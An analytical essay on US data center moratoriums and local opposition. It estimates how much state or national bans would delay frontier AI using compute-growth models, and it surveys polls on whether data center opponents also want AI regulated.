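Lacalle also objects that Congress might never satisfy the federal bill's conditions, so a temporary halt could last indefinitely. The bill's text supports this objection, because lawmakers would have to agree on AI products, jobs, wealth, climate and local consent before construction could resume. Some supporters may see this as an advantage, but a senator who wants only lower electricity bills has a reason to prefer a narrower law.

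The economist Matt Hasan makes a related argument to Newsweek, calling a national moratorium "blunt." He accepts that data centers can impose unfair costs on households but thinks developers should pay for the power and grid equipment they need. Many politicians in both parties prefer this approach. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 MW pay for the grid upgrades they cause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

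Senate Democrats blocked that bill, although Trump had said he would sign it. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* reports that critics considered the bill largely symbolic because states would not have to adopt the rules. Senator Chris Murphy called it "fakery" from a party that had spent years trying to stop states from regulating AI.

Industry and government disagree about how much the moratoriums will matter. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said after the elections that data centers would be harder to build, and shares in AI-related companies fell sharply as investors worried about new restrictions. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, expected construction to continue because most local measures would not affect existing projects, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*.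 Both may be right, because the measures could block future sites without stopping projects already under way.

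## Whether blocking data centers would slow frontier AI

A one-year ban on data centers in one typical state would probably delay frontier AI by hours or days, while a national halt might delay it by months. The delays differ mostly because developers can usually build in another state if one bans data centers, but have far fewer alternatives if the whole country does.

Blocking a data center would slow frontier AI only if it reduced the world's total compute, AI companies responded by training less, and having less compute slowed progress.

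### Training campuses and blocked projects

Masley knows of no case in which opponents blocked one of the dozen or so campuses where he thinks frontier training happens. He says this is partly because companies often build these campuses far from large numbers of angry neighbors, though he names xAI's Colossus in Memphis as an exception. He doesn't list the campuses, so his claim is hard to check.

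Many of the projects that opponents block would not have trained frontier models. AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk. Many of the projects are also too small. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that a 100 MW data center is large but "no longer frontier-training scale."

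The closest thing to a counterexample is Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, a campus in OpenAI's Stargate program. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, use government filings to reconstruct its troubles. The developers wanted to run the campus on two gas plants and applied for a separate permit for each. They promised to keep each plant just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which a plant counts as a major source of pollution. The state's environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

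After about 7,155 public comments, the department ordered a hearing and postponed its decision. Oracle, which is developing the campus with STACK Infrastructure, then replaced the turbines with fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, which the State Land Office had refused to let cross state land. In May 2026, federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029.

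Opponents slowed every step, but the pipeline seems to have caused most of the delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size, though it can delay one by months. OpenAI can also train models elsewhere in the meantime.

### Opposition compared with shortages of power and equipment

Data centers run late for many reasons besides local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be delayed. Up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no signs of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Axios lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition as causes.

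*Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites a similar estimate from another firm, Currence, and lists access to electricity first and resistance second. Big Technology, a technology newsletter, also describes power and equipment as the key factors for now, but suggests that political opposition could matter more as projects get bigger. None of these sources estimates how much of the delay opponents caused.

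The grid's problems began before the protests against data centers and would remain even if a town dropped its objections. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), which opposes moratoriums, lists slow permitting, equipment shortages and long waits to connect to the grid.

SemiAnalysis disputes the claim that half of projects are late. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for colocation centers changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it benefits from making its rivals look careless, but it also checks construction sites with satellite images. Sightline had found about 5 GW under construction in the US for 2026, and SemiAnalysis found more than that at just two companies.

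According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, most of the supposedly late projects were never going to open in 2026. Their developers had announced them without financing, equipment orders or a study of the grid connection. Opponents tend to stop projects of the same kind. In four Indiana counties that passed moratoriums, the firm's database showed no projects beyond the early stages. The firm also says Maine had less than 5 MW planned when its legislature passed a moratorium. That figure can't include the project in Jay, which needed an exemption and so must have been above the bill's 20 MW threshold. The firm presumably considered Jay too speculative to count.

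If SemiAnalysis is right, opponents had almost no effect on the computing capacity that opened in 2026. But that capacity is a weak test of the 2026 cancellations, because a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. A project that lost a zoning vote in 2026 might not have opened until 2028 or later.

Some industry observers think opposition has become a real constraint. Gradient Flow's *The Gap Between the Press Release and the Power Grid* describes how scattered zoning fights became more organized and had a greater effect on construction schedules. Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure’s Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance* agrees that resistance delays projects and leaves fewer politically viable sites, but calls it manageable.

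### Where a refused project goes

Nobody seems to have measured what share of blocked capacity developers build elsewhere, though there are individual cases, such as Tract's second proposal in the Buckeye area. The AI Now Institute cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. It uses the case to argue for a federal moratorium, because developers can avoid a local one by moving to a neighboring district with weaker protections.

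A developer facing local opposition has good reason to leave instead of fighting it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data center and found that getting it running quickly matters more than electricity prices, taxes or tariffs. Masley has the impression that the big AI companies mostly go elsewhere instead of fighting.

Data center developers have many sites to choose from. By April 2026, large customers, mostly data centers, had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 410 GW of connections. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis dismisses 311 GW of the requests as phantom projects, which still leaves about 100 GW.

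However, sites with power are much scarcer than sites in general, and the effect of a refusal depends on what the industry is short of. If it is short of chips or turbines, a refused project frees them for another site, and total compute hardly changes. Each refusal matters more if the shortage is of sites with both a grid connection and a council willing to approve a data center.

Singapore, the best-known foreign example, paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Developers kept building in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, as Asterisk describes, because one site for computing can often substitute for another. A pause in one small country therefore need not stop growth in its region, though those countries might have attracted many of the new data centers anyway. The pause also began before the generative AI boom. Singapore is a poor guide to a national halt in the US, which has about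 three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute.

### Whether companies would cut inference or training

A company with less compute than it planned for can restrict customers' use of its models or slow its research. Masley expects companies to restrict customers first, which he thinks would be bad for safety because models would keep improving while the public had less experience of what they can do.

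Masley offers no data for this, though it is consistent with Claude subscribers' complaints about usage limits when Anthropic was short of capacity. But revenue from inference also pays for training. In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW data center full of recent Nvidia chips initially earns nearly $200 million a month. A company that turned customers away to reserve capacity for training would have less money for the next generation of chips, and might permanently lose those customers to rivals.

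Blocking a site meant only for inference could even reduce training, because a company might have to use some of the chips at its training campus to serve users. The company would more likely protect the final training run of its next model and cut experiments. Experiments and unreleased models take up most of the compute that developers spend on research, so a company could cut a lot. The next model might still arrive on time, but later models would be set back.

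### How progress depends on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct research on this question. It projects how AI agents' time horizons would change if compute grew more slowly. Time horizon is a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months, while the compute used to develop AI also grew exponentially.

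Their model has three steps.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A, a number for how efficiently the algorithms use it.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, E. In the long run, A grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of E.
3. If companies keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C, E and A all depend on growth in the total. The growth rate of the time horizon is then a constant multiplied by the growth rate of total compute.

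So if the exponential growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. The lines flattened somewhat at the upper end, and the test covered only two families. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

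They then used OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. But recent models have improved faster than the seven-month trend, and if AI reaches one-month tasks before compute growth slows, the slowdown will not delay that milestone.

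These long delays come from compute growing more slowly for many years. A one-year ban in one state would not slow growth for that long, because growth can return to its old rate afterwards. A lasting national cap on data centers would be much closer to the modeled scenario.

The model also rules out what researchers call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and improve algorithms at an accelerating rate without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the bottleneck and that extra researchers, human or AI, cannot replace it, though they acknowledge that this is contestable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, suggests that compute limits will have a smaller effect. It predicts that they will slow growth in the time horizon somewhat, but that companies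 will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also says that substantial automation of AI research is likely once time horizons reach tens of hours. If that automation works without much more compute, blocking data centers will do much less to slow AI.

### Calculating the delay

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley reports the estimate without the calculation behind it. Narayanan apparently assumed that developers would build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic. If they built some elsewhere, the delay would be shorter.

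A simple formula gives a sense of where such a small number could come from. Suppose the world's AI compute normally grows by a factor *g* in a year. A one-year ban covers a share *s* of the new capacity, and developers build a fraction *d* of the blocked part elsewhere. Once the ban ends, growth returns to its normal rate. Then

delay in years = ln[*g* / (*g* − *s*(1 − *d*)(*g* − 1))] / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction measures how far compute has fallen behind, and dividing by ln *g* converts the shortfall into the time needed to make it up.

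For example, if the world has 100 units of compute and would normally have 300 a year later, it would add 200 units that year. If a state that would have hosted 2% of the new capacity bans data centers, it blocks 4 units. If developers build 80% of that elsewhere, the world loses 0.8 units and ends the year with 299.2. With compute tripling every year, the ban delays reaching 300 units by about 21 hours.

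A national halt has a much larger effect. If the US would have hosted 75% of the new capacity, the halt covers 150 units. Developers move 30% of that capacity abroad, and the world ends the year with 195 units instead of 300. Reaching 300 takes nearly five more months.

All of the table's inputs are illustrative. The rows use *g* = 3.

| One-year ban | Share of new capacity | Built elsewhere | Delay |
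|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 2% | 80% | 21 hours |
| One state, nothing moves | 2% | 0% | 4.5 days |
| Texas | 15% | 80% | 1 week |
| Ten states | 20% | 80% | 9 days |
| Ten states, fewer places to go | 20% | 60% | 18 days |
| National halt | 75% | 30% | 4.7 months |
| National halt, nothing moves abroad | 75% | 0% | 7.6 months |

The figure for Texas combines the 75% American share with Lacalle's claim that the state's pause put almost 20% of planned American capacity at risk.

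With no displacement, the formula gives Narayanan's delay of 5 to 10 hours if the state would have hosted 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's new compute. That share might fit New York, which has hardly any data centers according to *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Izaguirre, 2026), although developers had planned nearly 10 GW there. It is clearly too low for Texas, where a ban with no displacement would cause a delay of about five weeks. Narayanan may instead have used a larger share and assumed that compute matters less for progress.

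The delay depends far more on how much capacity moves than on the growth rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade. With *g* = 4, the delay falls from 21 to 19 hours for one state and to a little over four months for the national halt.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula calculates only the delay in compute, but progress also comes from better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate during a national halt, this growth would make up the lost compute in a little over two months instead of nearly five. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the halt would also slow experiments and therefore algorithmic progress, so the delay would still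 be close to five months.

A ban also takes time to work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes about 24 months to go from approval to operation, so a freeze on new permits would have little effect on the supply of compute for the first two years. Halting construction would affect it sooner.

After the ban, growth might be faster than normal. Chipmakers could keep producing during the ban, and companies could store the chips, find better sites and then build several campuses at once, which would recover some of the lost time. The formula also treats all compute alike. A company could respond to a shortage by moving existing chips from inference to training, in which case frontier development might not slow for a while. But blocking the one campus a company needed for its next model could delay that company by more than the campus's share of world compute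 suggests.

### Many bans, higher costs and a national halt

Defenders of the compute argument can reply that if one state bans data centers, others will follow. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggests that other governors could copy Governor Hochul's use of an executive order. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* also predicts more state restrictions, although it argues that another state will always build the data centers that one state refuses.

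That becomes less true as more states join. In the table, bans in ten states like the first delay AI by about nine days. If developers can move only 60% of the blocked capacity because so many states are closed, the delay doubles. Noahpinion similarly argues that bans in states run by Democrats mattered little as long as projects could go to places like Texas, but Texas then announced its own pause. Even so, bans would have to cover most of the country before the delay reached months.

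Opponents can also make data centers more expensive without stopping them. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, about $441 million. Most of the loss from a delay is revenue that arrives later, but a developer that has borrowed money may also have to pay interest while the site earns nothing. Lenders can renegotiate the terms of a late project or abandon it.

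A 5.5% loss would probably not stop one of the largest technology companies, though it could put a small developer that depends on debt out of business. Rich developers would have a reason to settle, because paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county, the price suggested by the University of Virginia survey, would cost less than half as much as a year's delay. The threat of delay may therefore get residents a better deal more often than it reduces AI training.

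Masley accepts that a national halt with export controls is a different kind of measure. He says he could be "really wrong" about the backlash if it led to such a halt, which he thinks might be good policy. Some opponents of the federal moratorium bill also believe it would slow AI. Koopman and Frazier argue in *The problem with pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI." They mean this as a criticism, but a safety advocate who wants a slowdown could see it as a reason to support the bill.

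A three-year national halt on the same terms as in the table would delay AI by about 14 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because other countries would have time to build more. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* tries to deal with this by proposing that the US and China agree to limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. It argues that self-improving AI systems would need massive additions of capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. Believers in a software-only singularity expect the opposite, and the question remains unsettled.

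Export controls may also be better at slowing the frontier than at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. The main techniques are well known, and they think rival governments can match frontier models within months.

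### Building abroad and government oversight

In *New York's Data Center Moratorium Risks Slowing America's AI Future* (2026), ITIF warns that one state's pause pushes investment overseas. Like the argument about China, this is a stronger objection to a national halt than to a single state's pause.

Carnegie's model gives some idea of where the projects would go. Among the ten countries it covers, the United Arab Emirates ranks first and the US second, largely because both get data centers running in about two years. If American projects took a year longer, the US would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

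But other countries could not quickly replace what the US builds. A typical project takes about 34 months in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. All the major European AI data centers that companies have publicly reported appear to contain less computing power than one Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses. The Gulf has money and energy, but the war between the US and Iran has made building there riskier. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the region, including OpenAI's planned data center. In the Carnegie model, a prolonged war would drop the Emirates to sixth place. NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* points out that American companies now face trouble both in the Gulf and at home.

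The export controls in the federal bill would block some of these moves. Without such controls, a national halt would slow AI less and leave the US government with less power over the training that continued. Masley makes this point but is unsure whether moving data centers abroad would be good or bad overall, partly because keeping them all in one country concentrates power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry more about data centers in authoritarian countries, which they think are more likely to hide failures and so raise the risk of a catastrophic accident.

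The US would keep some control over AI training that moved abroad. Congress could require an American company to test its models even if it trained them in Abu Dhabi. Inspecting a data center there or shutting it down in an emergency would be much harder, because the US would need the host government's cooperation.

A halt could also scatter computing within the US. Debate Arguments' *Resolved*, a brief for competitive debaters, predicts that a federal moratorium on hyperscale data centers would move most of them abroad and produce more small ones at home. Splitting frontier training across many buildings is harder than splitting inference, but a company with no other choice might try.

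Masley considers it lucky that frontier training currently needs a few gigantic campuses, which give off so much heat that governments can easily find them. A safety agency checking what companies were training could send inspectors to a dozen addresses. If the computing were spread over hundreds of smaller buildings, the agency would first have to work out which ones to visit.

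## Whether people who oppose data centers also want AI regulated

If blocking data centers does little to slow frontier AI, the case for an alliance depends mostly on the political argument, which works only if the opponents' supporters also want AI models regulated. Many of them probably want some AI regulation. Most Americans oppose data centers in their area, and most say the government regulates AI too little. These majorities are so large that many people must belong to both. But only a minority of opponents mention AI when explaining their opposition.

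### Two majorities and their overlap

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. In the survey, 61% opposed new data centers in their area, and 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Those numbers do not show how many people hold both views. At least 29% of adults must, because 61% and 68% add up to 129%, and at most 61% can. So between 48% and 100% of people who oppose data centers want more AI regulation. If the two views were unrelated, the share would be 68%, and opponents of data centers would be no more likely than other adults to want more regulation.

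Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers (69% against 54%) and to want more AI regulation (80% against 58%). This party difference probably raises the share of people who hold both views, but by itself it would add only about one percentage point. No pollster seems to have published the actual share.

Even a large overlap would not show that one view causes the other. Distrust of big companies, for example, might lead someone both to oppose data centers and to want AI regulated.

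Annenberg had asked the same questions in February and March. In about four months, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who wanted more AI regulation did not change. So whatever turned people against data centers did not increase public support for regulating AI, at least not that quickly. But people who already disliked AI may have turned against data centers after learning that the buildings were used for it.

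The question about regulation is also vague. When Annenberg asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life, people were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. A parent who says the government has done "too little" may want limits on chatbots for children but have no opinion about safety tests for frontier models.

### How much opposition has grown

Heatmap's repeated survey, conducted by Embold Research, shows the clearest trend. In August 2025, 43% of Americans supported a local data center and 42% opposed one, according to *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* (2026). A year later, 15% supported one and 75% opposed one, and strong opposition had risen from 24% to 61%. The latest poll covered 2,045 registered voters, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

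Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) shows a similar change and how much voters' answers depend on their distance from the data center. The table gives the share of registered voters who supported construction, then the share who opposed it. The April ranges come from two versions of the question.

| Where the data centers would be | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
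|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the US | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| The voter's local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Property near the voter's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

Embold Research is part of Change Research, so the two series confirm each other less strongly than polls by separate firms would. Annenberg used a different firm and also found a steep rise. In Virginia, 69% of voters said in 2023 that they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, and The Spokesman-Review reports a large drop since then.

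NBC's exit poll from November adds little to this. According to Truthout, NBC asked voters about "data centers and AI" together, so the results cannot show which one they had in mind.

### Why polls disagree about the level

The level of opposition is much less certain than the trend. The results below come from Annenberg, Heatmap, the University of Virginia, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, and a Harvard survey covered in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Others come from polls by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, and by The New York Times and Siena University, which TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) describes.

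| Pollster | When | Where the data center would be | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | November 2025 | Local area | 40% | 32% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | Local area | 21% | 49% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | Local area | about 25% | 71% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | Near home | 38% | 34% |
| University of Virginia | June 2026 | Local area | under 20% | 65% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | Local area | 14% | 61% |
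| Heatmap | August 2026 | Near their community | 15% | 75% |
| New York Times/Siena | September 2026 | Anywhere in the US | 34% | 61% |

Gallup and Annenberg surveyed people at about the same time in March, but their results differ by 22 points. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and about 30% didn't take a side, while nearly everyone in Gallup's survey did. Many of the opponents in Gallup's survey may have had only a mild preference, though 48% of its whole sample said they were strongly opposed.

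What people hear before a poll question can also affect their answers. In December 2025, over 60% of voters opposed a data center in their area after Clark and Halsey described its water and electricity use. An Ipsos survey at about the same time found 47% opposed to one near their community, according to Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers*.

None of this fully explains the Milltown poll's result. Milltown asked about data centers near people's homes, which normally increases opposition, yet found only half as much opposition as Heatmap did that month. Milltown's clients would welcome that result, but this does not prove the question was slanted. A difference this large is a reason to be cautious about quoting any single poll.

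Some people also haven't thought the issue through. In *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) asked 2,187 people in March about data center bans. They found that 35% supported a national ban, 20% opposed it and 45% were unsure. About 10% supported a national, state or county ban but also supported a data center in their own county, which such a ban would stop.

### The reasons people give

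In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution or noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills.

Gallup reports that most of the remaining opposition comes from concerns about AI. Masley found in Gallup's detailed results that 14% of opponents expressed negative views of AI and 13% raised specific concerns about it. Gallup did not publish the overlap between these groups, so the share who mentioned AI is between 14% and 27%.

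Other surveys give similar figures. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centers in their community. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), the researchers report that 13% of respondents expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. If the 13% refers to the whole sample, that is about 20% of the opponents. In the New York Times poll, 18% named distrust or dislike of AI and 10% named concerns about its regulation.

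One person in the August survey wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what many AI safety advocates want. Complaints about water, noise and bills were more typical.

AI seems to matter more to data center opponents when a pollster brings it up. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia asked people how much five factors, including "AI development," had influenced their opinion. Nearly 80% of opponents said they had considered all five. But when the same survey asked an open question, opponents most often used the words "water," "resources" and "environment." The open question is the better guide to what people have in mind, because people can easily agree that everything on a list matters.

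Online discussions also focus on local problems. *The Infrastructure Divide* used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers, which had 102,328 comments. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments. The paper grouped the opponents' arguments into four topics, none of which was the dangers of AI: resource use (42.8%), disputes over sites and secrecy (34.2%), political opposition (13%), and the accountability of politicians and companies (8%).

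However, the method makes resource complaints look more common among opponents than they are. The researchers told the model to count any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition to data centers, even if its writer might have accepted one on better terms. They also searched for terms such as "data center" and "server farms," so they would have missed people who attack AI without mentioning the buildings. And Reddit's users are not representative of the public.

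### Whether data centers stand in for AI

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." On this view, people oppose data centers because the centers are the most visible part of AI and the part that a county can refuse.

*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that people distrust AI, technology companies and big money, dislike new construction of any kind, and then take up complaints about water or bills. The post argues that these complaints aren't the real cause of the opposition, because answering them mostly doesn't win people over. Support for data centers is now lower than support for coal plants, which do far more harm to their neighbors' health.

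The post also notes that power lines are almost as unpopular as coal plants, which suggests that some of the hostility is toward building anything at all. Its writer, who worries about extinction from AI, thinks concern about that danger has so far contributed only a little to the opposition.

Masley thinks opponents are mostly angry about the data centers themselves. He argues that people who wanted to punish Amazon could fight its warehouses, but the warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the country. Only 8% of Americans strongly disapprove of Amazon, and 5% of Google. The share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed about the same since ChatGPT came out, while support for data centers collapsed within a year. He blames that collapse on years of news stories about water and electricity, some of them wrong.

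Masley admits that this conclusion would be convenient for him and that he "could be getting this one pretty wrong." He also accepts that AI matters to a minority of opponents and that others might be more willing to check what they hear about data centers if they liked AI more.

His point about warehouses is a good argument against the idea that people are mainly attacking big technology companies. His argument from timing is weaker, because a steady dislike of AI could produce a sudden backlash once companies proposed data centers in many more places. It would help to know whether people who disliked AI in the spring were more likely to turn against data centers by the summer. Annenberg reports that people's earlier AI use did not predict their later opposition, but it does not report whether their earlier opinions of AI did.

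People who oppose data centers may not know why they dislike them, so the reasons they give may be wrong. That doesn't show that their real reason is fear of AI. They could equally be reacting to secrecy or to their friends' anger.

### More direct tests

Milltown's researchers concluded that broader concerns about AI, big technology companies and economic fairness drive opposition to data centers more than living near one does, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026). This is evidence that concern about AI is linked to opposition, but showing that distance matters less doesn't rule out other explanations. Someone who lives 500 miles from the nearest data center can still object to its water use. A stronger test would compare how well opinions of AI and beliefs about water, bills and noise each predict opposition.

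The Harvard survey compared several such beliefs but did not include opinions of AI, so it could not detect their influence.

The National Security Institute's experiment comparing data centers with other facilities is better evidence that AI affects how people see data centers, since it suggested that they were judging the AI industry rather than the facilities themselves. But people can think poorly of an industry because of its wealth, its effect on jobs or its products, and only some of these reasons would lead them to support safety tests.

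Change Research tested whether mentioning AI affects opposition to data centers. One version of its April question said that data centers power technologies such as artificial intelligence, and the other said only that they store and process data. Mentioning AI raised opposition to national construction from 51% to 55% but made almost no difference to opposition to construction nearby. Perhaps people already associate data centers with AI. When ITIF's pollsters asked separately about data centers for AI training and for services such as online banking, support was 11 points lower for AI training.

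People who use AI often are much less worried about it, but they oppose data centers almost as much as everyone else. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But 64% of the non-users and 60% of the heaviest users opposed local data centers. If fear of AI were the main cause of this opposition, the heaviest users should have been much less opposed than the non-users.

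Young adults' opposition to data centers may be recent. In December 2025, Clark and Halsey found that younger people and people who used AI more were clearly more supportive of data centers. By the following summer, Annenberg found the strongest opposition among adults under 30, at 70%. The surveys used different methods, but together they suggest that opposition has spread to groups that had been more supportive.

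Worry about the environment predicts opposition to data centers much better than worry about energy does. Gallup found that 78% of people who worry about the quality of the environment oppose local data centers, compared with 52% of those who don't. The gap between people who worry about the cost and supply of energy and those who don't was only eight points.

### Safety rules as a condition

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports the poll that comes closest to testing the political argument. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that researches the implications of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. When asked about a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. When the data center came with AI safety guardrails, 38% wanted to keep it out and 47% would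 allow it.

The institute ran the poll itself, and the result is useful to anyone who wants AI safety rules. Mentioning the lack of rules does not seem to have inflated initial opposition, since the University of Virginia found 65% opposed in the same month.

The poll may mean that many people who oppose data centers want AI regulated and would drop their opposition if it were, or that almost any reassuring condition would have the same effect. The results can't show which is right, because the poll did not test the same voters' reactions to a noise limit or lower bills instead.

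Other polls favor the second reading. The safety rules made a 45-point difference, turning a 36-point deficit into a 9-point lead. In Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026), replacing fossil fuels with clean energy made a 41-point difference. The Rainey Center also found that voters became more supportive after hearing about grid upgrades, community benefits or the technology companies' pledge to protect ratepayers.

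In the institute's most striking result, voters given a choice between a data center with guardrails and one under no rules preferred guardrails by 74% to 6%. This doesn't show that 74% would accept the regulated data center. Only 47% had said they would allow it, so at least 27% of voters preferred it without saying they would accept it. The release nevertheless states that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans "would accept" a data center built alongside guardrails. Those figures match the forced choice and cannot be answers to the question on which only 47% said yes.

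Even so, the poll shows that most voters favor AI safety rules when offered them, but not that they would demand such rules unprompted or give up cheaper electricity to get them. If the first reading is right, it helps only the political argument, because voters who would accept a data center once Congress regulates AI would not help an advocate who wants fewer data centers.

### The party gap

Democrats oppose data centers more than Republicans do in every recent poll that compares the two parties, but most polls also find more opposition than support among Republicans. In Heatmap's August poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats and by 43 points among Republicans. Political scientists and organizers told Spotlight PA (2026) that the opposition comes from recurring local grievances rather than a single ideology.

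The partisan gap tends to be wider when pollsters ask about the whole country rather than the local area. In the New York Times poll, 75% of Democratic voters opposed building AI data centers in the US, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 49% in favor and 47% against. Annenberg found a gap of only 15 points when it asked about the local area. Some Republicans may want the country to build data centers to compete with China but not want one near their homes.

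Texas is an exception. A June poll of 1,200 voters there found 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans opposed to a data center in their community, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Majority of Texans oppose data centers in their community* (2026). But 62% of rural Texans were opposed, compared with 45% of Texans in cities. Rural areas tend to vote Republican, so people there may have a local reason to disagree with their party.

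It is unclear whether the partisan gap is widening. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that opposition has grown faster among Democrats. It cites a Politico poll by Public First in which 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home. In Change Research's December 2025 poll, Republicans were 23 points more likely than Democrats to support building data centers nationally. By April the gap was between 23 and 29 points, depending on wording and rounding.

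The midterm campaign may have made the issue more partisan. In the August survey, 48% of data center opponents planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. Some voters may have chosen a candidate because of data centers, while others may have adopted the view of the candidate they already liked.

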